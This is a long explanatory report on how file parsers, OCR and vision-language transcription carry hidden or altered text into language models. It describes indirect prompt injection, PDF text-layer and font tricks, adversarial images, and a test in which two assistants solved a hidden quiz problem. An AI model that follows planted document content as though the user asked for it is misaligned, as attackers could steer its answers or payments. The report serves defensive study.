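# Preprocessing components as unguarded entry points in AI systems

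## How files, images and speech become text for a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, work mainly on text. Much of what people want them to handle is in another form, such as a PDF invoice, a photographed receipt or a recorded meeting, so many applications use other software to convert it first. A document parser extracts the characters from a file, optical character recognition (OCR) reads the lettering in a picture, a captioner describes a photograph in a sentence or two, and a transcriber writes down speech. Each of these is a preprocessing component, meaning software that converts or reduces an input before the main model reads it. The main model is the one that answers the user or chooses what to do next, and the text it gets from a preprocessing component is called converted text.

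Converted text creates a security problem because a stranger may have written it, yet it enters the main model's input alongside the user's own words. The model may follow instructions that the stranger put in a file or repeat false figures from it. Developers often built their applications' filters, which block or flag content, to check typed messages or detect computer viruses, and converted text can enter after these filters have run or bypass them.

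### A quiz with a sixth problem

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, James Howard (2026) described a small, harmless case in November 2026. Howard prepared two versions of an Algebra II quiz as PDF files. On paper they looked the same, with five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second version had additions in its text layer, the characters that a PDF stores so that software can search them, copy them or read them aloud. Comparing the rendered pages, as drawn by a screen or printer, did not reveal these additions. Howard had added a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation, and some notes for any AI that came across them, including a request to identify its provider and version. The text layer also listed two of the visible questions in reverse order.

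Two AI assistants, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then received each file in a fresh session with the same neutral request for a complete worked answer sheet. Both solved the five problems and the challenge in the plain version. In the altered version, both also solved the hidden sixth problem correctly and noted that it was not part of the visible quiz. Claude wrote that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as document content, not as instructions, but it still solved the hidden equation. Neither assistant visibly complied with the notes, and both kept to the printed order of the questions.

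The four answer sheets are limited evidence, because Howard ran each assistant only once on each file and had no control over how either product processed the PDF. Howard claims no failure rate, but a single run can show that something is possible. In this case, the file gave a program a longer assignment than a person would see on the page, and both assistants completed the longer version.

### An invoice on its way to the main model

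A hidden algebra problem is harmless, but money depends on an invoice, so an invoice is a better case to follow step by step. Suppose a supplier emails a PDF invoice to a company whose accounts department uses an AI assistant that can schedule payments. A few days later, a clerk will ask the assistant which bills are due that week. Real systems vary in their parts and order, and some pass page images straight to the main model, but a common arrangement looks like this.

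| Step | Form of the content | Who controls it | Filter that commonly sits there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload scan | Raw bytes of the file | The sender | Malware scanner; limits on file type and size |
| Parser or OCR | Bytes or a page image go in, characters come out | The sender writes the words; the operator's choice of software determines which of them come out | Limits on time and memory; often nothing that examines meaning |
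| Splitting into passages | Short stretches of text | The sender's words, cut where the operator's settings dictate | Removal of duplicates; sometimes masking of personal data |
| Retrieval | A handful of passages that match a question | The clerk's question and the search software, acting on the sender's words | Access permissions; a relevance threshold |
| Main model | One sequence holding the developer's instructions, the clerk's question and the passages | Developer, clerk and sender together | A classifier on the clerk's message; the model's own training |
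| Tool call | A structured request, such as payee, amount and date | The main model's output, and through it anyone whose text the model has read | Format checks; spending limits; human approval |

The scanner at the first step looks for malicious code. It may compare the file with known malware, or open it in isolation and record what happens. An invoice that contains a misleading sentence correctly passes this scan, because nothing in the file will damage the computer that opens it.

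Software can extract text from a PDF in two ways, and few users ever see which one it uses. If the PDF has a text layer, the parser can copy the characters directly, which is fast and avoids recognition errors. If the invoice is a scanned paper page, it may have no text layer, and OCR has to read the image. The two methods can produce different text from the same file. Both produce a string of characters, usually without any record of the type's size and colour, its position on the page, or whether it was visible, so an amount printed in bold at the foot of the page looks the same as a line that no reader could see.

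Splitting the string into passages removes more context. Software usually computes an embedding, or list of numbers, for each passage. Passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a search can find related passages by comparing them. A passage from the second page may no longer include the supplier's name. It also will not show that it came from outside the company unless the developers attach a provenance label, a machine-readable record of where the data came from and how far it is trusted.

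When the clerk asks about the week's bills, the retrieval software looks for the passages closest in meaning to the question. An ordinary read-permission check at this step confirms that the clerk may read the invoice, but it does not determine whether the supplier's text should be able to steer the assistant.

The main model then receives the chosen passages with the question and may respond with a tool call, here a request to the payment system. A format check can confirm that the account number has the right number of digits, but a fraudulent account number would pass this check too. Approval by a colleague gives better protection if the colleague compares the request with something other than the assistant's summary of the invoice.

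### How a check misses converted text

The supplier's words would reach the main model unexamined even if every filter on that route worked properly. One reason is that the malware scanner checked the invoice file before its text was extracted. A voicemail attachment would have the same problem, because the scanner would check the audio file before the transcriber produced any text.

A check can also run at the right time but on the wrong representation of the content. If the company has an employee glance over each invoice, or has an image classifier examine a picture of every page, both inspect the rendered page, while the main model receives the text layer. Howard's comparison of the two quizzes was this kind of check, and it found no hidden problem because none was visible on the rendered page. Security researchers have studied in some detail such split-view documents, whose extracted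 text differs from the page a person sees. A filter that reads only the text layer can also fail, because it misses the content of a scanned invoice whose words are all in the image.

Sometimes the check covers only what the user typed. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* describes this as a habit of engineering teams that build retrieval systems, who apply their controls against injected instructions only to user input. Wiz is a security vendor with a commercial interest in the gap, but the habit is easy to understand. Users attacked early chatbots through the chat box, so that was the natural place for a guard. In the accounts department, the guard checks the clerk's harmless question and lets it through, but doesn't check the passages retrieved for it.

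Fixing one of these faults can leave the others in place. A developer might fix the timing by moving a classifier so that it runs after OCR, but apply it only to the OCR output. If the parser also passes on the text layer, no filter checks that text. The classifier has to examine the same string that the main model will receive, and it may still fail to recognise what is wrong with it.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

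Prompt injection means steering a language model through its input against the intentions of whoever built the application. The term dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something that makes the model depart from the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that a model later reads while doing a task for someone else. In the invoice case, the clerk is not the attacker and the clerk's employer stands to lose the money, so checking the clerk's typing for signs of bad intent does little good.

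In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi, Mishra and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated a range of attacks on applications built around language models. In one, they placed an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article. A mock search application they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4 read the article and was led to a second set of instructions elsewhere. Another attack succeeded even though the instruction was encoded. A filter that searches the original characters for suspicious phrases would have found only the encoded text.

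Greshake and colleagues also put an injection in an image and gave it to LLaVA, a model that accepts both pictures and text, to make the model misclassify the image. To their knowledge, this was the first visual prompt injection. They distinguished it from older attacks that alter an image's pixels to confuse a system's vision component. Their injection targeted the language model behind that component. The demonstration aimed only to produce a wrong label, but they thought images could conceivably carry injections like their text-based ones.

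### One stream for instructions and data

The weakness arises because the application joins the developer's instructions, the clerk's question and the retrieved passages into a single text for the main model. Software divides that text into tokens, short pieces of words that each correspond to a number, and the model computes each token of its answer from the whole sequence so far. Special markers show where the developer's part stops and the user's part starts, and AI companies train their models to give the parts different weight. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and training produces only a tendency to weigh the parts differently. The retrieved passages must affect the answer to be useful, and no rule in the computation stops a sentence in one of them from affecting it as a sentence from the clerk would.

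Databases once had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands in a field meant for, say, a surname, and a badly written program runs them. The standard remedy is the parameterised query. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately, so the database never interprets the surname as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI agents, notes that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, makes this comparison in its current account of prompt injection.

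Models have some resistance even without a firm boundary. Both assistants in Howard's experiment ignored the notes that addressed them as AI systems, which were the items that most resembled an attack, but they accepted the item that resembled the rest of the task. A sterner warning to treat documents as data probably would not have helped, because the quiz problems were data and the user had asked the assistants to solve them. The assistants needed to know which problems belonged to the assignment, and they could not determine that from the extracted text alone.

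### The OWASP definition

Many companies use OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models as a baseline, and prompt injection has ranked first in every edition. The latest edition (OWASP, 2026) came out in August. It defines prompt injection as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). According to Respan's summary, the input may be text, an image, an audio track or a video. It need not be readable by a person or appear in the interface. Respan adds that this edition is the first to explicitly cover instructions hidden in image and audio files.

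OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the corresponding entry in the previous edition, already stated that an injection need not be visible or readable to humans "as long as the content is parsed by the model". That condition fits a PDF's text layer well. But the entry defined the vulnerability in terms of "user prompts", which poorly describes an invoice that no user wrote. The newer definition, as Respan gives it, refers simply to input, and the list of sources that follows includes retrieved content and tool output.

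Prompt injection's place at the top of the OWASP list rests more on professional opinion than on recorded attacks. Respan reports that OWASP sorted 6,639 real incidents into categories for the 2026 edition, then based a quarter of the ranking on that record and three quarters on a community vote. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but a low count would fit equally well if practitioners overrate the threat. Controlled experiments are more informative because the experimenter knows what went into the file and can see what came out of the model.

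### Three kinds of harm

A hostile file can do damage without containing any instruction. Suppose the text layer of the invoice gives a different bank account from the one on the rendered page. The assistant reports the account from the text layer, and the clerk trusts the assistant and pays the wrong account. The model has accepted the file's content as evidence, as it normally does, and a filter that looks for commands will find none. A longer chain of software makes this worse, because a later component may act on the wrong figure several steps after the document was read, without anyone having looked at the figure or the document.

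The more familiar harm is that the assistant obeys instructions in the hidden text, such as to send the payment elsewhere or pass on other suppliers' invoices. A filter has more evidence to detect here, since the text has to express a request in some form. The damage depends on what the assistant can do. One that can only summarise will produce a bad summary, while one with access to the payment system can lose money.

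Howard's sixth problem falls between these two. It was phrased as an instruction, as quiz problems are, but it worked by passing for a genuine part of the document. Real cases will often mix the two, and a defence that depends on sorting every sentence into fact or command will have trouble with them.

The remaining harm is to the preprocessing component itself, when a malformed file crashes the software or makes it run an attacker's code. In 2016, security researchers disclosed a flaw of this kind (CVE-2016-3714) in ImageMagick, a widely used library for converting and resizing pictures. A crafted image could run commands on the server that processed it. Conventional software security has methods for finding and repairing such bugs. From here on, this report covers false evidence and obeyed instructions, which need a different approach because they can occur even when the preprocessing software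 works correctly. For example, the software that extracted the sixth problem from Howard's quiz copied out the characters in the file, as a text extractor should.

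## Document parsers and the difference between page and text layer

Adobe designed PDF to make a page look the same on any screen or printer. Extracting the words from that page is a separate process that uses different information in the file. Even in a valid document, the extracted text can differ from the displayed page, which is all that most users see.

### Drawing a page and recovering its characters

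A PDF page is largely a list of drawing commands. These might choose a font, move to a point on the page and paint a row of glyphs, the shapes that readers recognise as letters. Each glyph is identified by a number. To show the word "total", a viewer looks up five numbers in the font and paints the corresponding shapes, without needing any information about which letters they represent.

A parser needs to know which character each glyph represents, but a viewer can display the page without that information. The international standard for PDF, ISO 32000, has a clause called *Extraction of Text Content* that distinguishes the meaning of text from its rendered appearance and describes several ways to identify characters, in order of priority. The parser first looks for a table called ToUnicode, which pairs each number in the font with a character in Unicode, the common numbering system for the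 world's scripts. If the font has no such table, the parser can work out the character from a standard encoding or from the font's name for the glyph. If that fails too, the clause allows the software to choose a character, so two parsers can follow the standard and still produce different text.

A file can also declare the text for part of a page in an entry called ActualText. The *FAQ* on AI from the PDF Association, the format's industry body, lists logos and ornamental initials as common uses, since software would otherwise find only a drawing. Kirkpatrick (2016), answering for Adobe on a web-accessibility mailing list, gave the example of "fi", which a font may draw as one joined shape although a search needs two characters. Features like these help blind readers and make documents searchable, and they work because the text can differ from the shapes on the page.

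The PDF standard also defines no reading order for text extraction, and a typical PDF does not represent sentences or paragraphs, according to the toolmaker Apryse's documentation, *Extracting text from a PDF on Server/Desktop*. The program that creates the file can write the drawing commands in any order. In a harmless example from the PDF Association, a search for "final check" finds nothing, although the phrase is visible on the page, because the search software follows the order of the file.

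Liu and Ming (2026) point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that ISO 32000 does not require the drawn page and the extracted text to agree. They think AI services are wrong to treat extracted text as having the meaning the user saw. They don't consider the format defective, since it predates language models and keeps the two paths separate for good reasons.

The page and text layer can also differ in innocent files. PDF/A, the archival version of the format, has a basic level that guarantees a document's appearance for decades but does not require a table of characters. Hendall (2026) argued in *Why PDF/A's conformance level "b" fails machine reading* that the most dangerous result is text that looks plausible but is wrong, because the software reports no error. This complicates detection, since a mismatch between page and text is weak evidence that somebody meant harm.

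### PDF Mirage

Researchers exploited this mismatch well before anyone uploaded PDFs to a chatbot. *PDF Mirage* (Markwood, Shen and colleagues, 2017) used altered fonts to mislead three kinds of online service. The shapes these fonts displayed on the page did not match the characters stored in the file. All three kinds of service extracted the stored text and avoided OCR because of the computation it required.

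Markwood and colleagues first targeted software that assigns conference papers to reviewers by comparing vocabulary. They rebuilt the system used by INFOCOM, a computer networking conference, with 2,094 papers by 114 members of a security conference's programme committee. They showed that an author could steer a submission towards a chosen reviewer without changing how it looked. They also got copied papers past the plagiarism checker Turnitin, with similarity scores that were low but not suspiciously close to zero. To test search engines, they altered five well-known papers so that the page displayed gibberish while the text remained searchable. Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo returned the disguised documents. The attack failed on Google, although Google did index them.

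As a remedy, Markwood and colleagues proposed drawing each glyph that a document uses, once per font, and checking whether it looks like its declared character. This requires recognising 100 to 2,000 characters, instead of running OCR on a whole document of 50,000 to 75,000. In their tests it was faster and more accurate than OCR on the full document. The check covers only fonts, so it would not detect a hidden sentence in an unaltered font, or visible words extracted in the wrong order.

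Altering a font so that the page shows different words from the text layer is an old trick, but it is more serious when a language model answers questions about the file. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested altered fonts on six AI platforms. Most of the platforms that relied on extracted text produced the wrong words, while those that used OCR still produced the right ones.

### A test for faithful extraction

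Liu and Ming, at Tulane University, went beyond fonts and asked what a parser's output should preserve. Their criterion, semantic integrity, compares V(D), the claims a person can see in document D, with X<sub>e</sub>(D), the claims in the text that extractor e produces from it. The extraction is sound if X<sub>e</sub>(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it. It is complete if X<sub>e</sub>(D) includes every claim in V(D) whose absence would change the result of the user's task.

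A lease might say, "The tenant must give the landlord 30 days' written notice." If the extracted text adds that the tenant must also pay a fee on leaving, the extraction is unsound because that claim isn't visible on the page. It is also unsound if the text gives 90 days, because this contradicts the page. If the text omits the word "written", every remaining word is correct but the extraction may be incomplete.

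If a parser drops the word "written" from a notice clause, whether its output is incomplete depends on the question. A tenant who asks how much notice to give still gets the right answer. One who asks whether a phone call is enough may get the wrong answer and lose the right to leave on time. Liu and Ming therefore define a material claim by its effect on the task, so a parser can lose a page number or line break without failing the test. They apply the same standard to the main model's final answer.

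Semantic integrity concerns fidelity to the page, not whether the page is true. A landlord who openly prints an unfair term does not violate it, nor does a supplier whose visible invoice contains a false total. The visible page could also contain an instruction to the AI system. Semantic integrity guarantees only that a person who inspected the page had a chance to notice such content.

### Four ways to separate the text from the page

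Liu and Ming call each repeatable mismatch between a drawn page and its extracted text an extraction gap. They found 25 and sorted them into four families. The lease can illustrate all four.

In a semantic override, the file declares characters that differ from the shapes on the page. The reader sees "30 days", but the parser outputs "90 days". A filter has no extra sentence to find because the false number replaces the real one. Three gaps work this way, and altered fonts like those in *PDF Mirage* are semantic overrides.

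Hidden text is the largest family, with 11 gaps. The file contains an extra sentence, perhaps about the fee, that the drawing instructions leave invisible. A parser that collects characters without checking whether a person could see them will include it. Howard's sixth problem was an addition of this kind.

The three reading-order gaps involve only visible words. If a parser follows the order of the drawing commands instead of the layout, "the tenant must give the landlord" can come out as "the landlord must give the tenant". A filter that compared the words on the page with those in the extracted text would find the same words in both, even though the obligation now falls on the other party.

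An attacker can also exploit the eight font-decoding gaps without hiding a passage. The font draws the right shapes but lacks some of the information that identifies its characters, so the parser guesses, and different parsers guess differently. The lease's "30" might become another number, an unrelated symbol or nothing. An attacker who knows how a particular parser guesses can choose what it gets wrong. A filter that removes invisible text doesn't prevent this, because the affected text is visible.

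### What the researchers measured

To find the gaps, Liu and Ming started from a machine-readable model of the PDF standard. A language model proposed places where two programs might handle the same structure differently. To test these guesses, the researchers ran 532 groups of small files through open-source PDF programs. In 154 groups the programs drew different pages or extracted different text, including 72 where the text differed. Many of those 72 shared a cause. Merging them and keeping only stable cases left the 25 gaps, 14 of which had no direct counterpart in the earlier work the researchers surveyed. They don't present the catalogue as complete.

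The researchers then tested 16 processing stacks, meaning parsers together with any software wrapped around them. Ten of these could both draw a page and extract its text, so the researchers compared each program's text with its own drawn page. None of the ten matched on all 25 tests. Adobe Acrobat did best with 9 mismatches, partly because its text export failed on several of the font tests and the researchers did not count failures as mismatches. PDFium, the engine in Google's Chrome browser, had 22. The other six stacks only produce text for later software to use, and they passed on the wrong text in 10 to 20 cases.

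Following the standard closely did not always help. Kirkpatrick wrote in 2016 that software that ignores ActualText violates the standard. The two gaps that use ActualText affected half of the ten programs that also draw pages, but none of the six text-only stacks.

A wrong extraction matters only if it changes an answer, so Liu and Ming also tested seven commercial AI services that accept PDFs through an official API. For some test files, the service had to summarise a short news article, such as one about a library reopening, in two or three sentences. For others, it had to give a short answer from the document. None of the ten drawing programs showed the planted claim or answer on the page. They ran each test ten times and counted a summary as a successful attack only if the model presented the planted claim as part of the document, not if it warned about hidden text.

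Every service failed on at least 12 of the 25 gaps, and the worst failed on 21. As a control, each of the seven services also processed 36 test documents five times each, with the same questions but the gaps removed. No service produced a planted claim or answer in these 1,260 runs. This is strong evidence that the files caused the errors, since a model that was guessing or misreading would have produced a few of them by chance.

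A gap counted as exposed if either kind of test succeeded even once in ten tries, so "21 of 25" is not a failure rate for ordinary documents, or even for malicious ones. But of the 169 combinations of gap, service and task that succeeded at least once, 161 succeeded at least eight times out of ten. With only ten tries, even a combination that succeeded every time could have a true success rate as low as 72%.

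Liu and Ming planted harmless claims rather than commands, so their results concern false evidence. A model that repeats a hidden sentence about a library might still refuse a hidden order to transfer money. The test files were also only one page long, and a search through the thousands of passages in the accounts department's system might never retrieve the planted one. Liu and Ming did place 14 of the gaps in an existing PDF without changing how its first page looked, and at least one of the six text-only stacks recovered each marker. However, they did not repeat the main experiment on such files.

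### The same model with different text

The main measurements date from March 2026, and companies have since released newer models, but a newer model does not necessarily come with a newer parser. Liu and Ming found that three Anthropic models of different sizes, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, were exposed to the same 15 gaps, presumably because Anthropic's service prepared the file the same way for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 were both exposed to 21. GPT-5.5 was exposed to 18, and the three gaps that no longer affected it hid text by distorting its size or position.

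How a model was accessed could matter more than which model it was. In a comparison of each company's API with its web chat product, the web chat product had more exposed gaps for some companies and fewer for others.

| Service | Gaps exposed through the API | Gaps exposed in web chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |
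| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen (Qwen-Long by API, Qwen 3.5 in chat) | 17 | 13 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |

Exposure sometimes also depended on which company hosted the model. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 17 gaps through Microsoft's Azure and 21 through OpenAI's own API, while Sonnet 4.6 was exposed to 15 through both Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock. Ollama and LM Studio, desktop applications that run models on the user's own computer, also put the wrong text into the model's input, for 16 and 17 gaps respectively, because each has its own parser.

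A company that tests a model through the API may therefore learn little about the chat window its staff use. It often can't find out which parser the product uses, since vendors rarely publish this. Liu and Ming found that a four-page test file was enough to tell all 16 processing stacks apart by their output. An auditor, and presumably an attacker, could use such a file to find out how a product processes documents, though in a commercial product the result would point to a type of parser rather than an exact version.

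### Spreadsheets, slides and the role of the parser

Liu and Ming could not see inside the commercial services, so they inferred from patterns across products that the parser matters more than the model. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested the idea more directly with Microsoft Office files. Unlike PDFs, these files store values separately from the rules for displaying them. A budget spreadsheet may contain 1,000,000 but show $1,000, since accountants often set a column to display thousands. Six of seven spreadsheet extractors returned the stored 1,000,000.

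Li gave three recent models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, text from one widely used extractor and asked simple questions, such as the total due on an invoice. Every model answered wrongly in all ten trials of each of four scenarios when the text came from altered files, and correctly every time when it came from clean files. The models and questions were the same, so the text must have caused the errors. Claude checked the inflated total against the individual items, but they added up because the extractor had inflated those as well.

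That last detail weakens the common hope that a sufficiently capable model will detect when a document makes no sense. A model that sees only the text cannot detect a consistent error, though it may detect an inconsistency.

Products were misled less often when the model inspected the file itself. In October 2026, Li tested five kinds of misleading Office file on four chat assistants and four coding agents, which are models that can write and run programs. None of the files contained instructions to the model. In one, a contract slide that visibly read "Contractor indemnifies Client" could reach the model with the parties swapped, so that the client would cover the contractor's losses. The files misled the products in 64% of 400 trials, and every product was misled by at least one kind. Google's Gemini assistant was misled in all its trials, but Google's coding agent Antigravity in only 22%.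 Anthropic's chat assistant was misled in 80% and Claude Code in 24%. Antigravity and Claude Code had unpacked the files and looked at their parts, while two other agents that relied on standard extraction were misled in more than 80% of trials.

The comparison between assistants and agents is less controlled than the experiment with fixed text, because the agents got more specific requests and may have used different models. Li also used few documents for each kind of file. The two sets of results still agree, and they extend Liu and Ming's conclusion to newer products and to files that office workers handle every day.

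### Filters for hidden text

Of the 16 stacks that Liu and Ming tested, only OpenDataLoader advertised a fix in the parser itself, a built-in filter for prompt injection hidden in PDFs. In the configuration they used, it suppressed only three of the 11 hidden-text gaps. It also let through one semantic override and two changes of reading order, none of which it was designed to catch. The commercial service Kimi K2.6 also had partial success, keeping most hidden paragraphs out of its summaries, but hidden fragments still corrupted many of its short answers.

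It would be worthwhile for developers to add rules for the hiding methods these filters missed, and GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.4 looks like the result of such a change. But those rules would not catch the swap of tenant and landlord, because that swap isn't hidden.

### Reading the drawn page

A service can avoid most of these gaps by rendering each page as an image and reading that, so that the model gets what a person would see. Gemini's web chat seemed to do this in Liu and Ming's tests, where it was exposed to none of the 25 gaps on one-page files. The researchers then padded the files with harmless pages. Two longer versions produced the same result, but on a still longer one Gemini was exposed to 21 gaps, including every semantic override and every hidden-text gap, with no indication in the product that anything had changed.

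Liu and Ming infer that Gemini switched to text extraction for long documents, probably to save money. They could not confirm this from outside, but Li puts the cost of extraction at roughly a hundredth of that of having a vision model read the rendered pages. Using the cheaper method for long files is a reasonable engineering decision, but it is unfortunate for security because people are least likely to check long contracts and reports themselves.

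The PDF Association recommends extracted text over OCR for "born-digital" documents, which are exported directly from software rather than scanned. Doubrov (2026), in *Is PDF a problem for AI?*, calls OCR a fallback for when extraction fails. They argue that OCR is slow, makes mistakes, and misses annotations, replacement text and anything else that isn't clearly visible. Luo and colleagues instead favour drawing the page first for security-sensitive uses.

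Parsing the file directly and running OCR on the rendered page are both reasonable, because they guard against different errors. A company that indexes its own reports wants everything in the file and has little reason to suspect its own authors. With a stranger's invoice, the content that OCR misses is also content that the clerk never saw, and losing a bookmark matters much less than paying the wrong account. Rendering the page does not remove visible instructions, and whether models obey them less readily in an image is a separate question.

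A system could compare the extracted text with what OCR reads from the drawn page. Liu and Ming suggest a similar check as a longer-term defence but did not evaluate a full version. Such a check would have to tolerate OCR errors and innocent mismatches of the kind Hendall describes, and someone would have to decide which differences are acceptable.

### Scanning the file's structure

Liu and Ming built a lighter-weight scanner that ignores what the text says and looks for the file structures behind their gaps between page and text layer. It has to run before or alongside extraction. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) also notes that the evidence of why a text is suspicious may already be missing when a check is run only on the extracted text.

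The scanner took less than 0.3 seconds per PDF on a collection of academic papers, compared with more than 20 seconds for rendering the pages and running OCR on the same computer. Its rules recognised all 25 gaps in the researchers' own test files. This test checks that the rules work as written, but it is little evidence of how the scanner would perform against an attacker who had read them. The scanner also flagged five of seven samples from another group's toolkit; the other two used methods outside its scope.

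False alarms are easier to judge because Liu and Ming ran the scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers. It reported a semantic override with high confidence in 0.46% of the web files and 0.02% of the papers, and hidden text in 0.28% and 0.04%. It never reported changes in reading order with high confidence, since ordinary columns and tables produce them. Font problems were much more common in the papers, at 6.81%, or about 320 documents. Liu and Ming examined 30 of these by hand and found them all harmless, mostly caused by typesetting software that leaves out the character table.

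A university that blocked every flagged file would therefore reject many honest papers. The researchers recommend using the scanner to sort files, then comparing the page and text more closely in any file it flags. In a published assessment of the study, the reviewers objected that the rules have no setting that trades missed attacks against false alarms, and that a file may contain one of these structures without being dangerous. These problems limit the scanner's use for blocking files automatically, but they matter less if flagged files are only sent for slower, safer processing.

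### Rebuilding what a person would see

For Office files, Li uses a different defence, Prism, which applies the format's own display rules and passes only the result to the model. It drops what the default view hides, includes the footers that a reader would see, and converts a stored 1,000,000 to the displayed $1,000. Searching for suspicious structures would be hopeless in these files because ordinary ones contain them too. In Li's sample, 71% of ordinary presentations contained speaker notes, and 7% of spreadsheets displayed a value materially different from the stored one.

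Prism took about half a millisecond per document, because display rules settle most questions without drawing anything. When they can't, mainly for the arrangement of text boxes, Prism draws the document with two separate programs, has a vision model read each version, and flags the region if the readings disagree. That takes about 12 seconds, and almost every presentation needs it. Prism corrected all five kinds of misleading file, as well as 28 new variants of the four kinds that need no drawing. In checking mode, it flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents. It has not been shown to work against text that is technically visible but that no person would notice, a case that display rules alone cannot settle.

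Fonts would complicate a version for PDFs. The drawing commands determine which shapes appear and where, but if the file's mapping from shapes to characters may be false, software has to identify the letters from their shapes. It would therefore still need OCR, at least for the few hundred glyphs that Markwood and colleagues proposed to check.

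## Words inside images: OCR, screenshots and typographic attacks

If a service renders each page of an invoice as an image and reads the image, a sentence hidden in the text layer never reaches the main model. But the supplier also wrote the words in the image, and these can mislead or instruct the model even when they are too faint for the clerk to notice. Photographs and screenshots carry the same risk, although they have no text layer.

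### Two routes from a picture to the main model

Words in an image can reach the main model through an OCR component, which extracts the text and passes on only that text. Attackers who wrote instructions in images commonly relied on this route, according to a research post by the chipmaker NVIDIA.

On the other route, the main model is a vision-language model, which accepts pictures and text together. Typically, a vision encoder divides the picture into small squares and turns each into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The model then processes these embeddings in one sequence with the embeddings of the user's words. No software writes out the words in the picture as characters before the model answers, so when the model reads an amount off a photographed receipt, the amount first exists as text in its answer.

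The choice of route determines what each filter can examine.

| Filter | If OCR converts the words | If the model reads the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the user's typed message | Misses the words | Misses the words |
| Text classifier after OCR | Can examine the string that the main model will receive | Has nothing to examine unless developers add OCR for this purpose |
| Image classifier | Examines the picture, often for violence or nudity and not for wording | The same |
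| Person looking at the picture | Sees the visible words, but not OCR's mistakes | Sees the visible words, but may miss faint ones that the model can read |

Developers can add OCR to the second route, where the main model reads the pixels, just to give a text classifier something to check. The OCR output may differ from what the model reads, much as a PDF's text layer may differ from the visible page. Any words that the model can read but the OCR software cannot will go unchecked.

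### Mistakes in OCR engines

An OCR engine usually finds the lines of text on a page and runs a neural network along each one. The network estimates how likely each character is at each position, and the engine outputs the most likely sequence. On a clean invoice, accidental errors tend to be small, such as reading a zero as the letter O, and many produce a non-word that a spelling check would catch. An attacker, however, can aim for errors that look like correct text.

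In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018), Song and Shmatikov slightly altered images of printed text. A person still read the original words, but Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR engine, output words with the opposite meaning. These errors also caused mistakes in language software that took its input from the OCR. Rendering a PDF page as an image before reading it protects against altered fonts, which have the same effect, but not against this attack, because the pixels themselves cause the false reading. Two years later, Chen and Xu disguised such changes as watermarks, which most readers of office documents have learned to ignore.

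Song and Shmatikov used Tesseract's network to calculate their changes to the image. An attacker who does not know which OCR engine a company uses has a harder task. When the attack works, someone would have to compare the sentence with the image to see that it is wrong.

### OCR by vision-language models

Many newer tools do OCR with a vision-language model, which receives a picture of the page and a request to transcribe it. These models cope well with handwriting, tables and poor scans, but they produce text that is likely in context, so they may turn a smudge into a sensible word that was never on the page. An older engine often turns the same smudge into a jumble of symbols.

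*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on a transcription task that people find easy. Each of the 300 pictures contained two phrases, laid letter over letter, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. In the example that gives the study its title, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN". The lettering came from Decoy Font, which Eric Lu released earlier in 2026 to show people a message while giving AI models a decoy.

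Ten volunteers typed out what they could read, two to a picture. At 512 by 512 pixels, they got the outlined phrase exactly right in 99.7% of cases and the shaded phrase in 96.3%. The researchers then tested two models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When asked to transcribe all the text, the models got the outlined phrase right in 80.3% to 98.7% of the pictures and the shaded phrase in none. Even when the researchers told the models that there were two phrases and how to look for each, no model read the shaded phrase correctly in more than three of the 300 pictures.

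Shrinking the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels reversed the result. The thin outlines disappeared, so neither people nor models could read the outlined phrase any more, but the models now read the shaded one in 93.7% to 100% of the pictures and the volunteers in 98.7%. The models could evidently read soft shading, but the sharp outlines had interfered. Resizing a picture can therefore change which words a model finds in it.

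The detailed instructions raised Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's average from 1.09 to 1.99 phrases per full-size picture. It almost always supplied a second phrase, which was almost always wrong, even though the researchers had told every model not to guess. A few of the models' attempts contained some correct letters, with likely ones filling the gaps, but most had nothing to do with the shading. Claude Sonnet 5 nearly always returned a single phrase. For an accounts department, omitting a phrase is better than inventing one, since a missing line may prompt someone to check and an invented one probably won't.

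İncidelen and colleagues used one style of lettering, only English phrases and a small group of volunteers, and they did not test either layer on its own. They suggest that stamps and watermarks could cause similar problems, though they did not test any. If they are right, an assistant could miss a faint "PAID" stamp across an invoice and schedule the payment again. A person glancing at the page would see nothing odd, because both the stamp and the print underneath would be legible.

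A vision-language model used for transcription might also follow instructions written on the page. An older OCR engine such as Tesseract can misread a sentence but cannot act on it. A vision-language model receives the transcription request and the page's contents in one sequence, so a sentence on the page could conceivably lead it to omit a paragraph or change a figure. The transcript passed to the main model would then contain no trace of the instruction that altered it, so a filter checking the transcript would not find the instruction.

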